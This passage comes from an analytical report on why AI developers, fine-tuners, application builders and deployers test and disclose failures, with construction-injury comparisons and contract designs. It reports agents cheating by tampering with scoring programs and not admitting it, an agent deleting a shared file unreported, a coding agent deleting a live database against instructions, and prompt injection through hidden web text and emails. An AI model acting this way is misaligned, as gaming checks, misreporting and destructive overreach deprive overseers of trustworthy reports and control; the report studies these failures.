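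The prediction fits the testing on record fairly well for faults that appear in only one use. Developers run some tests closer to their customers' needs, though, such as Google's medical benchmarks for MedGemma and OpenAI's policy checks on customers' fine-tuned models.

#### Why they test so much

The prediction is wrong about catastrophes. Developers would pay for only a tiny part of the damage from one, yet they put a great deal of work into testing for catastrophic risks.

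Part of the explanation is that developers could bear some of the cost directly, as California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack illustrates. Another part is that California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. But as Mowshowitz notes, nobody forced OpenAI to invite assessors into its offices. OpenAI links the invitations to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. A company may keep voluntary commitments partly to avoid a stricter law.

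Reputation seems to matter too. Altman made the promise about access in response to a similar one from Anthropic, which suggests that the two companies are competing to look trustworthy. Sales are a less convincing motive. A bank might pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but it probably wouldn't pay more because the developer has studied whether the model could sabotage the developer's research.

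The people who run these companies may also want to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not doing so is profitable. This motive is hard to distinguish from concern for reputation, because both would lead a developer to publish much the same reports. One clue would be how much testing a developer does without planning to publicise it.

#### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where it publishes its own tests of many developers' models. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five attempts at each version. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted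 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Among 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. These rates don't measure how much testing the developers did, because a developer may have found the cheating and released the model anyway.

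The most informative comparison is between two Google models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google presumably supplies both on similar terms, so the share of any loss that Google bears can't explain much of the difference. Differences in how Google trained the two models probably matter more. Similarly, a construction firm's injury rate depended more on its trade than on its place in the subcontracting chain.

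Heavy testing also doesn't guarantee that a model has no faults. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not acknowledge it when asked.

### Fine-tuners

Many fine-tuners have little money to lose and customers who can't see what the extra training changed, so the incentives predict very little testing.

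Han and Takahashi (2026) came closest to a count in *Safety Direction Adapter*, while looking for fine-tuned models on which to test a safety patch. They started with models that people had adapted from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and posted on Hugging Face. They used a keyword filter to keep the model cards that contained terms related to fine-tuning or safety, then used a small language model to classify each remaining card by whether it documented any safety aim or measure. They did the same for several other base models.

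| Base model | Derivatives found | Cards kept by the filter | Cards judged to mention safety | Share of all derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 521 | 60 | 4.8% |
| Four small models, including Llama-3.2-1B | 2,688 | 1,298 | 147 | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 324 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 12 | 9.1% |

The last column is even weaker evidence of testing than it seems, because a card could qualify without reporting a test, and even by announcing that the fine-tuner had removed the model's safety training. Of the 19 fine-tuned models Han and Takahashi picked out for closer study, 11 had a safety note, and at least four of those notes were about removing or reducing refusals. The judge may also have made mistakes. If it wrongly counted 5% of the Llama-3.2-1B cards that didn't mention safety, about 24 of the 60 it counted would be errors.

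But some fine-tuners may test their models without reporting it. Many of the derivatives are also probably experiments that nobody will ever use, so they don't need more testing than they get.

A safety note is also a poor guide to behaviour. Among the 19 models, Aegis-SFT-DPO was trained on a content-safety dataset and had a safety note about it, but scored 14 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama. Vikhr, which had no safety note, scored 6 points higher than Meta's version.

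#### Larger studies of model cards

Larger studies cover both base and fine-tuned models, and their results depend heavily on the method. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on Hugging Face and reports a safety risk assessment for 9.8% of them. However, it reports no statements of intended use, although these are common, so its method probably missed safety information as well.

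*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives a much higher figure, with about 65% of 100 model cards mentioning safety evaluation, though often superficially. Chance can't explain the gap, because a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of only about nine points. The sample may be unusual, since more than 90% of its cards described the model's computing requirements. By comparison, an earlier study of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that only 14% disclosed their training data.

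When model cards do discuss risks, the testing is often left to someone else. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) quotes warnings as vague as "makes mistakes" and describes many that advise against using a model in critical applications without rigorous testing. A fine-tuner who writes this leaves the testing to the application builder, who may do it or may take the warning for standard wording and ignore it.

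All of this fits the prediction. But a hobbyist with no budget and no red-teaming experience would leave the same record, so these counts can't show that incentives are the reason.

### Application builders

An application builder is closer to the harm and more likely to have to pay for it, but its customers can't easily tell how safe the product is. Given these incentives, we would expect it to do plenty of testing for whatever buyers ask about and much less for everything else.

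The best evidence comes from Staufer and colleagues, who collected public information on 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five mainly operated a web browser or computer, and 13 were platforms for businesses to build agents for their own work.

| Public information found | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| A compliance standard, such as SOC 2 for data security | 25 |
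| A bug bounty or other programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Safety results from the company's own tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

For 23 of the agents, Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing at all.

These builders' record roughly matches what we would expect from their incentives. Most have a data-security certificate, which business buyers often want. Buyers are probably less likely to ask whether anyone has red-teamed the agent, and few builders publish that information.

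#### Firms that also train the model

All four system cards came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which train the models inside their own agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also accounted for all three cases of third-party testing. A company that both trains the model and builds the agent has no separate supplier to rely on, so it has more reason to test. But these companies also have far more money and safety staff than most builders. Doing both does not guarantee openness, either. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of the index's safety fields, while Moonshot, a Chinese company that also trains its own models, had information in one.

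OpenAI's own products allow a fairer comparison, because the same company develops all of them with the same money and expertise. OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT Agent, which it runs for the public, but not for AgentKit, which customers use to build agents. Like similar platforms, AgentKit offers optional guardrails and provides little information about built-in protections. OpenAI may be free-riding on its customers' testing, but it also can't test agents that customers haven't built yet.

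Lack of money is also unlikely to explain the results for business platforms in general. These platforms had no public information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Yet they include products from Microsoft and Salesforce, which could easily afford more testing.

#### Tests that nobody published

Staufer and colleagues distinguish "none found" from "none". For example, HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, hired the security firm PacketLabs to attack its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results. In principle, the developers of all 25 agents with no published internal safety results could have tested them without publishing what they found, so the number of agents with internal testing could be anywhere from 5 to 30.

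The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and only four companies offered substantive comments. A company with good results could easily have mentioned them then, so the low response makes extensive secret testing a little less likely. But such a company may have stayed silent because it shares its results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, or because its lawyers would rather publish nothing.

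Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is also an ambiguous case. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations or third-party testing of the agent. In 2025 outside security researchers showed that text hidden in a web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands. Perplexity may not have tested for this, or its tests may have missed the problem. It has published research on reducing such attacks, so it must have learned of the danger before long.

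The index is nearly a year old and leaves out products built for a single field such as medicine. The builder of a notes summariser might well test more than these companies do, particularly if the product needs a medical regulator's approval.

### Deployers

A hospital bears most of the loss in many of the earlier examples, so we would predict from the incentives that deployers test more than anyone else. We would also predict gaps in testing where the hospital can't see inside the product, or where a test costs it far more than it would cost an upstream firm.

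It is unclear whether this happens. Stanford and Severance Hospital both tested their tools, as predicted. But each also helped build its tool, so neither case shows what a small clinic does with software it has bought.

Surveys that measure only the use of AI don't help to check the prediction. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. Some of those organisations may have tested their agents thoroughly and others not at all.

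A more useful survey would ask a random sample of deployers whether they had tested one named product on their own records before using it, how many cases they had checked, and whether they had changed anything as a result. Without these details, a hospital that spent a week red-teaming its software and one that only watched a sales demonstration might both say they evaluate their AI.

The agent index shows that builders leave a good deal of work to deployers. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up, but no technical containment of the agent. Business platforms also generally leave customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't anticipate every use and the deployer can't inspect the underlying model. If deployers don't know they are responsible for this work, they may not run some tests,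 even though they would bear the loss.

### Telling the explanations apart

A missing result could have several causes, and each would respond to a different change in the firm's circumstances.

| Possible reason | What should increase testing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The firm bears too little of the loss | A larger share of the loss | Fits the business platforms, but not developers' work on catastrophes |
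| The firm lacks money or skill | Funding, training or free tools | Plausible for small fine-tuners, unlikely for large companies |
| The firm doesn't know about the risk | A warning about the specific fault | Plausible for fine-tuners and deployers, but nobody has measured it |
| The firm tests but doesn't publish | Nothing, because the tests already exist | HubSpot's unpublished security test |

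Money is less of an obstacle to some tests than it appears. Han and Takahashi used 15 public benchmarks to measure safety and abilities, and running them on a model as small as Llama-3.2-1B should take little compute. A fine-tuner who skips even the safety benchmarks probably doesn't know that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, or has no reason to care. Checking whether a medical model omits allergies is much more expensive because it takes doctors' time.

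The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which takes effect this month, will allow a better test of the prediction because it will increase what many application builders stand to lose without giving them any more money or skill. If builders that sell in Europe start to test more than similar builders that sell only in the United States, that would be good evidence that a builder's share of the loss affects how much it tests. If their testing doesn't change, either they were already testing enough or something other than liability is holding them back. Ha took a similar approach with Korean manufacturers.

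The comparison would have some weaknesses. News of the directive may alert builders to faults they hadn't considered, so some of the increase in testing could come from better knowledge. Builders that fear being sued may also publish less even if they test more. Researchers would therefore need unpublished results from before and after the change, but the agent index can supply a baseline only for what companies had made public.

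## Predicting which incidents will be disclosed

Most of the evidence on testing comes from what firms chose to publish, and their incentives to publish differ from their incentives to test. A firm that finds a fault can usually fix its own product and avoid some losses. If it also discloses the fault, most of the benefit goes to other firms and their users, while the firm itself risks claims, higher insurance premiums and lost contracts.

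Suppose the application builder discovers that the fine-tuned model behind the notes summariser sometimes drops allergies, and adds a check that catches these omissions. Thirty other products use the same model. A warning would save the makers and users of each product an expected $20,000, or $600,000 in total. The builder has already fixed its own product, so it gains none of this. But the warning might prompt a patient harmed before the fix to sue the hospital, which would then claim against the builder. If the warning makes a successful claim 10 percentage points more likely, and a contract caps the builder's liability at $200,000, issuing it costs the builder an expected $20,000.

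Without the cap, the builder would pay the patient's whole loss of $1 million, and the warning would cost it $100,000. A firm that bears a larger share of the loss has more reason to test, but it can also have more reason to keep quiet about what it finds.

Some firms gain from disclosing an incident. An application builder may need the fine-tuner to repair the model, or may expect the fault to become public anyway and want to tell its customers first. Disclosure is therefore most likely when outsiders can already see the failure or the firm needs help to fix it, and least likely when only the firm knows about the failure and can work around it alone.

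### Injuries missing from the official logs

Construction firms face a similar choice whenever a worker gets hurt. Washington State University's *Accident Under-Reporting and Safety Climate* explains that an injury can be missing from the official figures because the worker didn't tell the employer or because the employer didn't tell the regulator.

In their study of the subcontracting chain, Conner and colleagues review why injuries go unreported. Workers hesitate to report minor injuries, employers are lax about reporting or unsure what the rules require, and reported injuries can raise a contractor's insurance premiums.

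Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013), in *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*, surveyed union plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters. Of the 135 who replied, 36 had at some time failed to report an injury. Most of the 36 had thought the injury too small to report, 13 weren't sure that work had caused it, and nine feared that contractors wouldn't hire them again. These reasons are plausible, but only 22% of the workers who received the survey answered it, so the true proportion who had failed to report an injury may be quite different.

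GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), an audit for the US Congress that covered all industries, reports that employers may also leave injuries out of their records because they fear higher insurance costs or losing bids for new work. In GAO's survey of occupational health practitioners, 53% said company officials had pressed them to play down injuries or illnesses, and 47% said workers had. An owner that picks contractors with low injury rates may therefore reward some of them for poor record-keeping.

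The best measurement of the gap comes from Probst and colleagues (2008), as reported in CPWR's *Topics in Construction Safety and Health*. They studied 1,390 employees of 38 companies on one large building site in the north-western United States. The site's owner had arranged insurance for the whole project, so the researchers could compare medical claims with the injury logs that each company kept for the federal regulator.

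The logs contained 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year. Another 10.90 per 100 were missing, about 78% of the injuries that should have been logged. The missing injuries had already produced medical claims, so most of the gap probably arose when companies filled in their logs, not because workers didn't report their injuries.

Companies with a poor safety climate failed to report 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% at those with a good one. At those rates, a company with a poor climate and 10 injuries per 100 workers would report 1.9 of them, while one with a good climate and 5 injuries per 100 workers would report 2.65, so the more dangerous company would look safer. The study covered a single site, and its 78% figure may not be typical, but it shows that official figures can rank firms in the wrong order.

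Deaths are much harder to hide than injuries, so they are a useful check on injury figures. Dong, Fujimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Injury Underreporting Among Small Establishments in the Construction Industry*, found that US construction businesses with 10 or fewer workers had 46% of the industry's deaths but only 19% of its recorded injuries that led to days off work. Even if accidents at small firms are deadlier, for instance because help arrives later, that could hardly explain so large a difference. Dong and colleagues estimate that the official survey captured 60% of severe injuries among white workers at these small businesses, but only 25% among Hispanic workers.

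If AI firms behave similarly, small fine-tuners and application builders will disclose the least, so a low number of reported failures will be weak evidence that their products are safe.

### How far news of a missed allergy would travel

A report about the notes summariser can stop being passed on at more points than a report of a construction injury can. Suppose the medical training taught the model to leave some allergies out of its summaries, and a doctor notices one omission just before prescribing penicillin.

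At first only the doctor knows that the summary left out the allergy. The patient is unharmed and the next one is waiting. The doctor may not be sure whether the software dropped the allergy or nobody ever entered it. Reporting the omission could also mean admitting to having nearly relied on the summary without checking the record.

If the doctor does report it, the hospital's safety team knows that the summary was wrong but not why. Whether the hospital has to tell the application builder depends on its contract and on the rules for medical devices. The hospital may hesitate to tell the builder if the contract makes its doctors responsible for checking every summary, because the report would show that a check had nearly failed. The hospital also has to protect the patient's privacy. It can remove identifying details before sending the record, but the edited record might no longer trigger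 the fault.

A confidentiality clause could then keep the news from reaching other users. If the clause covers information about the product's performance, the hospital may tell the builder but not another hospital that uses the same software. The analyst needs to read what the clause covers and whether it exempts safety reports.

The builder can run the record through its complete application and confirm that the page listing the allergy reached the model, so the fault lies upstream. It then has a good reason to tell the fine-tuner, which can repair the model. It has less reason to tell its other customers, who might ask for refunds or look for past injuries. It could instead add an allergy check and describe it as a routine update, which would resemble the buried findings that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes in cyber insurance.

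The fine-tuner has a similar problem with its own customers. If it fixes the fault in a new version without saying so, some of them may keep the old one because they see no reason to repeat their tests, and their doctors would go on missing allergies.

A doctor's report of an omission has to pass to the hospital, then to the builder, and then to the fine-tuner, which can fix it. If half of all reports get through each step, a rate invented for illustration, one omission in eight reaches the fine-tuner. A fault in the base model would need a fourth step, and only one report in sixteen would reach the developer. Even if every doctor reported every omission, only a quarter of the reports would reach the fine-tuner if the other two steps still passed half.

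Anonymous reporting would make firms less afraid to disclose incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that governments make it easy for firms to send anonymised reports to a shared database. However, the details that would help another firm find the fault, such as the model version and the type of record, may also reveal which hospital or builder sent the report.

### What public incident records show

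Only a small and unusual selection of failures becomes public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, up to early September 2026. Its main analysis covers the 336 in which a generative AI system itself took the action. A real person or organisation suffered harm in 81 of these, or 24%.

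The registry distinguishes real harm from a demonstration that harm is possible, though newspapers might call either one an incident. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer.

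How an event became public almost entirely determines whether it involved harm. The table adds up the registry's figures for the 336 records.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| The system failed without any attacker | 38 | 34 | 89% |
| Someone reported a flaw through responsible disclosure | 164 | 2 | 1% |
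| Researchers published a demonstration | 78 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 336 | 81 | 24% |

The overall figure of 24% therefore depends mainly on how many flaws and demonstrations researchers publish. If they published another 100 demonstrations that harmed nobody, the share would fall to 19%, even though no agent would be safer.

Comparisons between kinds of agent have the same problem. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but the two groups had different mixes of disclosure types. Observed attacks and failures without an attacker accounted for 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems and only 7 of the 83 about assistants. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares involving harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. These records therefore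 don't establish whether autonomy increases risk.

One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding those raises the share of records with harm to 31%. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. They say the registry can't measure how often agents fail, and suggest using it to find kinds of failure that existing tests miss. For example, one popular set of 1,054 test cases contains only attacks, so it would not detect an agent that deletes a database without being attacked.

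An omitted allergy is also a failure that involves no attacker. Security researchers can win prizes and professional credit for showing how to attack a product, but a hospital gains little from publicising a near miss. Only 38 of the 336 records are failures without an attacker. That share probably reflects who has a reason to publish at least as much as how often such failures happen.

#### Why counts are not rates

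The number of recorded incidents combines three things, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain:

recorded incidents = uses of the product × harmful failures per use × share of failures reported

Suppose doctors use the summariser for 1 million summaries one year. It makes 20 harmful omissions, and the doctors report 10% of them, or two. The next year they use it for 4 million summaries and the rate falls to 10 harmful omissions per million. They report 20% of those 40 omissions, or eight. A newspaper relying on the reports might write that failures had quadrupled, although the rate of harmful omissions had halved.

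Records can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched one incident database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because some records summarised many cases.

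Even the largest developers don't have complete counts of their own failures. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the runs behind two cases it reported. Anthropic's first scan for a set of four incidents missed one of them. Both developers disclosed what they found, so a gap in the public record doesn't always mean that someone hid an incident.

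#### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used this rule to compare 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved described in their official filings before and after each incident. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk and looked for matches.

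For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk in its filings either before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in its filings.

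One would expect this pattern if companies mainly disclose what might cost them money. It isn't evidence of concealment, because the rule only requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. The warnings are also less useful than one might think from the 67% figure. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A hospital would learn almost nothing about its summariser from a sentence saying that AI products may contain errors. Companies themselves also reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

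### Flaws that several products share

Silence does the most damage when many products share a flaw in one base model, because each builder might have to discover it separately.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to notify every affected developer has to fill in a separate form for each. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

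Most of the forms ask only for the model's name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. A doctor using the summariser probably knows the product's name but nothing about the model inside it.

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, to deal with some of these problems. The user fills in one form, and the tool can send the report to any developers, security agencies and databases the user selects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar system, in which disclosure centres tag each report and firms subscribe to the tags they care about. Meta, for example, could subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and receive every report about that model.

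Tags should work well for a flaw in a named base model but less well further downstream, where a fine-tuner may rename its model and a builder may not tell customers which model it uses. A report about a summariser built on the base model would then carry the summariser's name and never reach anyone subscribed to the base model. Connecting the two would require a record of each model's ancestry, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely provide one in a standard form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning and APIs.

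Firms sometimes have a good reason to delay disclosure. If a hidden line in a scanned letter can make the summariser reveal patients' data, publishing the details before builders have a fix would help attackers. A report that the summariser omitted an allergy gives attackers no method to copy, so the builder has much less reason to wait before warning other hospitals.

### Reporting duties and the gaps between them

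A law can change the calculation by penalising silence, but the current AI laws reach only some layers and some kinds of incident.

| Layer | What it must report under the AI laws | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a very large model | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office (AI Act, Article 55) | Without undue delay |
| | Critical safety incidents, to California (SB 53) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
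| | Critical safety incidents, to New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | 72 hours |
| Fine-tuner | Nothing, unless it passes the EU's computing threshold | None |
| Application builder | Serious incidents with high-risk products, to a national authority (AI Act, Article 73) | Usually 15 days, or 10 if someone has died |
| Deployer | Serious incidents with high-risk products, to the provider and then the authority | Immediately |

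The two rows on high-risk products will matter only once the EU's delayed rules for those products start to apply. Even then, if the summariser is a medical device, Article 73 will apply only to breaches of fundamental rights, and the separate rules for medical devices will cover injuries.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out harms that most people would call serious. They describe the California and New York laws as even narrower, covering only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. If a base model omitted allergies from summaries, the incident would fit none of those categories, even if several patients were hurt.

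Near misses are another gap. If the doctor remembers the penicillin allergy in time, nobody suffers the harm that would make the error a serious incident under Article 73. A hospital using a high-risk product would still have to tell the builder if it had reason to think the product was dangerous, but one corrected summary may not seem like reason enough. Yet near misses can often warn a firm of a problem before anyone gets hurt. *Deviant Machines* similarly argues that a good reporting system for frontier developers would include failures they contained.

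The largest gap is in reporting failures that a deployer sees but an upstream firm caused. A hospital can report a wrong summary to the builder, and the builder may have to tell an authority, but neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires the builder to tell the fine-tuner or the developer whose model it used. The deadlines also generally run from when a firm learns of an incident, so a developer's 72-hour deadline may start a year late, or never, if nobody tells the developer.

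Reports that do reach an authority may not be shared any further, so an authority that hears from one hospital may be unable to warn others. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's two kinds of report go to different bodies, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that neither state law requires publication.

Regulators will also struggle to tell whether firms obey reporting rules. After US employers had to start reporting hospitalisations within 24 hours, *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) checked compliance in Michigan by matching employers' reports to records from the state's 134 hospitals. AI has no comparable records to check reports against. A regulator that received no reports about the summariser couldn't tell whether the software was safe, the doctors had missed its mistakes,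 or the builder had withheld them.

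## Choosing contracts, inspection and insurance that get tests done

A remedy for one cause of missing tests may do nothing about another. Making a fine-tuner bear more of the loss won't lead it to test for a fault it has never heard of, and a firm with almost nothing to lose won't run tests just because the software is free. The table pairs the common causes with remedies that don't require a new law.

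| Why the test is missing | Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm bears too little of the loss | An indemnity or payment that depends on the test | The loss or fee that the other firm takes on | The firm runs the cheapest test that qualifies |
| The buyer can't tell a good test from a bad one | An inspector who works for the buyer, or a right to rerun the test | The inspector's fee | The inspector can't get access to the system |
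| The firm couldn't pay for a serious accident | Insurance that requires test results | Premiums | Insurers compete on price and stop asking for results |
| Many customers would benefit, but none enough to pay alone | Joint funding | Organising the group | Customers wait for others to pay |
| The firm lacks money or skill | The buyer pays, or another firm runs the test | The test itself | The other firm lacks the data or the weights |
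| Nobody realised the test was needed | A contract that names the test and the firm | Negotiation | The list leaves out the fault |

### Indemnities that depend on testing

Microsoft promises to defend business customers against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims over what its AI services produce. Some services, such as Azure OpenAI Service, let customers change the model's instructions and filters. Customers using these services must meet the conditions in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* to keep the protection.

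Customers must instruct the model not to infringe copyright and, for some uses, turn on particular filters. They must also test their own product for other people's content, for instance by red-teaming, and address any significant, continuing copying they find. They keep a report of the results and fixes, and must give it to Microsoft if they make a claim. When Microsoft adds a condition for an existing service, customers have six months to meet it.

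The conditions don't apply to products with fixed safety systems, such as Microsoft's Copilots, and customers don't have to test Microsoft's own services. Customers therefore only have to test what they can change.

Copyright suits this arrangement. A tester can compare the model's output with an existing article or program to see whether the model copied it. Microsoft supplies filters that catch copied text, so the customer can easily fix much of what it finds. Microsoft can also afford to pay, which makes its promise worth having. But customers have to produce the report only when they make a claim, so one that never expects a lawsuit could skip the test to save money.

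Injuries and financial losses are harder to cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, reports that the large model vendors' indemnities for intellectual property don't extend to death, bodily injury, discrimination or AI-driven fraud.

Suppose the notes summariser's application builder would lose $1 million if a summary left out an allergy. A $40,000 test would cut the chance of this from 5% to 3%, saving the builder only $20,000 on average, so the builder doesn't run it. The base-model developer then offers to cover the builder's whole loss if the builder has run the test.

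| | Builder's expected cost | Developer's expected cost | Total for the two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity, no test | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Conditional indemnity, test done | $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |

The builder is $10,000 better off and runs the test. But the builder and the developer together are $20,000 worse off, because most of the benefit goes to the hospital and its patients. The developer would make this offer only if it gained something else, such as more customers or fewer claims against itself.

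A workable indemnity for physical harm would also need a more precise condition than "red-teaming". Otherwise, if a patient were hurt, the firms would argue about whether the testing had been good enough. For the summariser, the contract could require a test on 1,000 long records, each containing a known allergy, with no allergy omitted from the summaries. A pass would show with 95% confidence that the omission rate on similar records is below about 0.3%. A bank's loan assistant would need a different test, perhaps one that compares the repayments it quotes with the correct figures.

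The developer should see the test results before the product goes into use. If the builder finds a fault, the contract should let it keep the indemnity once it has fixed the fault and passed a new test. Otherwise, the builder will have a reason not to look for faults. The builder should also bear some of the loss, perhaps 20%, because a fully protected builder gains nothing from testing beyond what the contract requires.

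### Flow-down clauses for testing

The hospital usually has no contract with the fine-tuner, so it needs the application builder to pass testing duties upstream. A useful clause specifies each duty and how the hospital will know that a firm has carried it out.

| Subject | Possible term for the fine-tuner | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Named test | Summarise 1,000 long records before and after the medical training | Prompts, raw outputs and scoring method |
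| Access | Let the hospital's expert use both versions of the model | A working connection to each |
| Retesting | Repeat the test after any change to the weights | A dated result for the version in use |
| Incidents | Report any confirmed omission within seven days, including one at another customer | A record of the fault, without patients' details |
| Payment | Receive most of the fee after the expert has checked a sample | The expert's report |

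The builder needs its own version of these terms, with retesting after any change to the model, instructions, guardrails or search settings.

Naming the test in the contract also protects the smaller firm. *A Practical Guide to Negotiating Tricky Clauses in Prime and Subcontracts* (Choi-Brochu, Woods and Davison, 2026) warns that construction subcontractors often have to accept main-contract terms they had no chance to negotiate. A fine-tuner could similarly promise to test "the system" when it has only the model.

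#### Why unverified clauses produce paperwork

A survey of the contractors who built Denver's airport suggests that a firm's own account of its safety practices can be misleading. *Risk Factors for Injury in Denver Airport Construction* (Glazner, 2001) reports that contractors who said they consistently used a large number of safety practices had significantly higher injury rates, even after the researchers adjusted for other influences. The practices probably didn't cause the injuries. The researchers' explanation was that contractors gave the answers they thought they should give. A hospital that asks its suppliers whether they red-team their models should expect answers of the same kind.

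The fine-tuner can also save money by running a superficial test, which in the earlier example cost $5,000 instead of the $40,000 for a proper one. If the hospital pays $50,000 for a test but refuses to pay when it catches a superficial one, it would have to catch at least 70% of superficial tests to make them unprofitable. If a fine-tuner that was caught would also lose $200,000 in future profits from the hospital, catching 14% would be enough.

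These checks cost less when the expert has access to the prompts, the scoring method and both versions of the model. The expert might then rerun a sample for $5,000, instead of charging the $25,000 that ruled out the deal earlier. The rerun would show that the results are genuine, but not that the 1,000 records resemble the hospital's own.

#### The US government's 2026 clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for US federal agencies, has a clause for suppliers of large language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026, but GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking.

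*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the terms most relevant to testing. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. The agency can run its own automated tests on the system its staff use. If the contractor identifies a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate, it has seven days to tell the agency what changed, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found.

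These are good terms for any buyer to copy, but they mostly give the agency a chance to test rather than require the contractor to run a particular test. As Zava points out, an evaluation period is of little use to a buyer that has no test cases of its own. A promise of "reasonable efforts" is also weaker than a guarantee. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to provide the new version as soon as it can.

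The clause covers only part of the AI supply chain. A June draft had separate flow-down terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The final version applies only to subcontractors that handle government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). That limit makes sense for a clause mainly about protecting data, but a fine-tuner that delivers a finished model and never handles government data appears to fall outside it, even if its training caused a fault in the model.

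Contractors can show compliance through flow-down clauses, signed statements from subcontractors and records of their own checks, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Commenting on the draft clause, Letson and colleagues noted that such statements depend heavily on other firms being accurate and complete. The clause's most valuable terms are therefore probably the agency's rights to test the live system and to suspend use of the model at any time.

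### An inspector who works for the buyer

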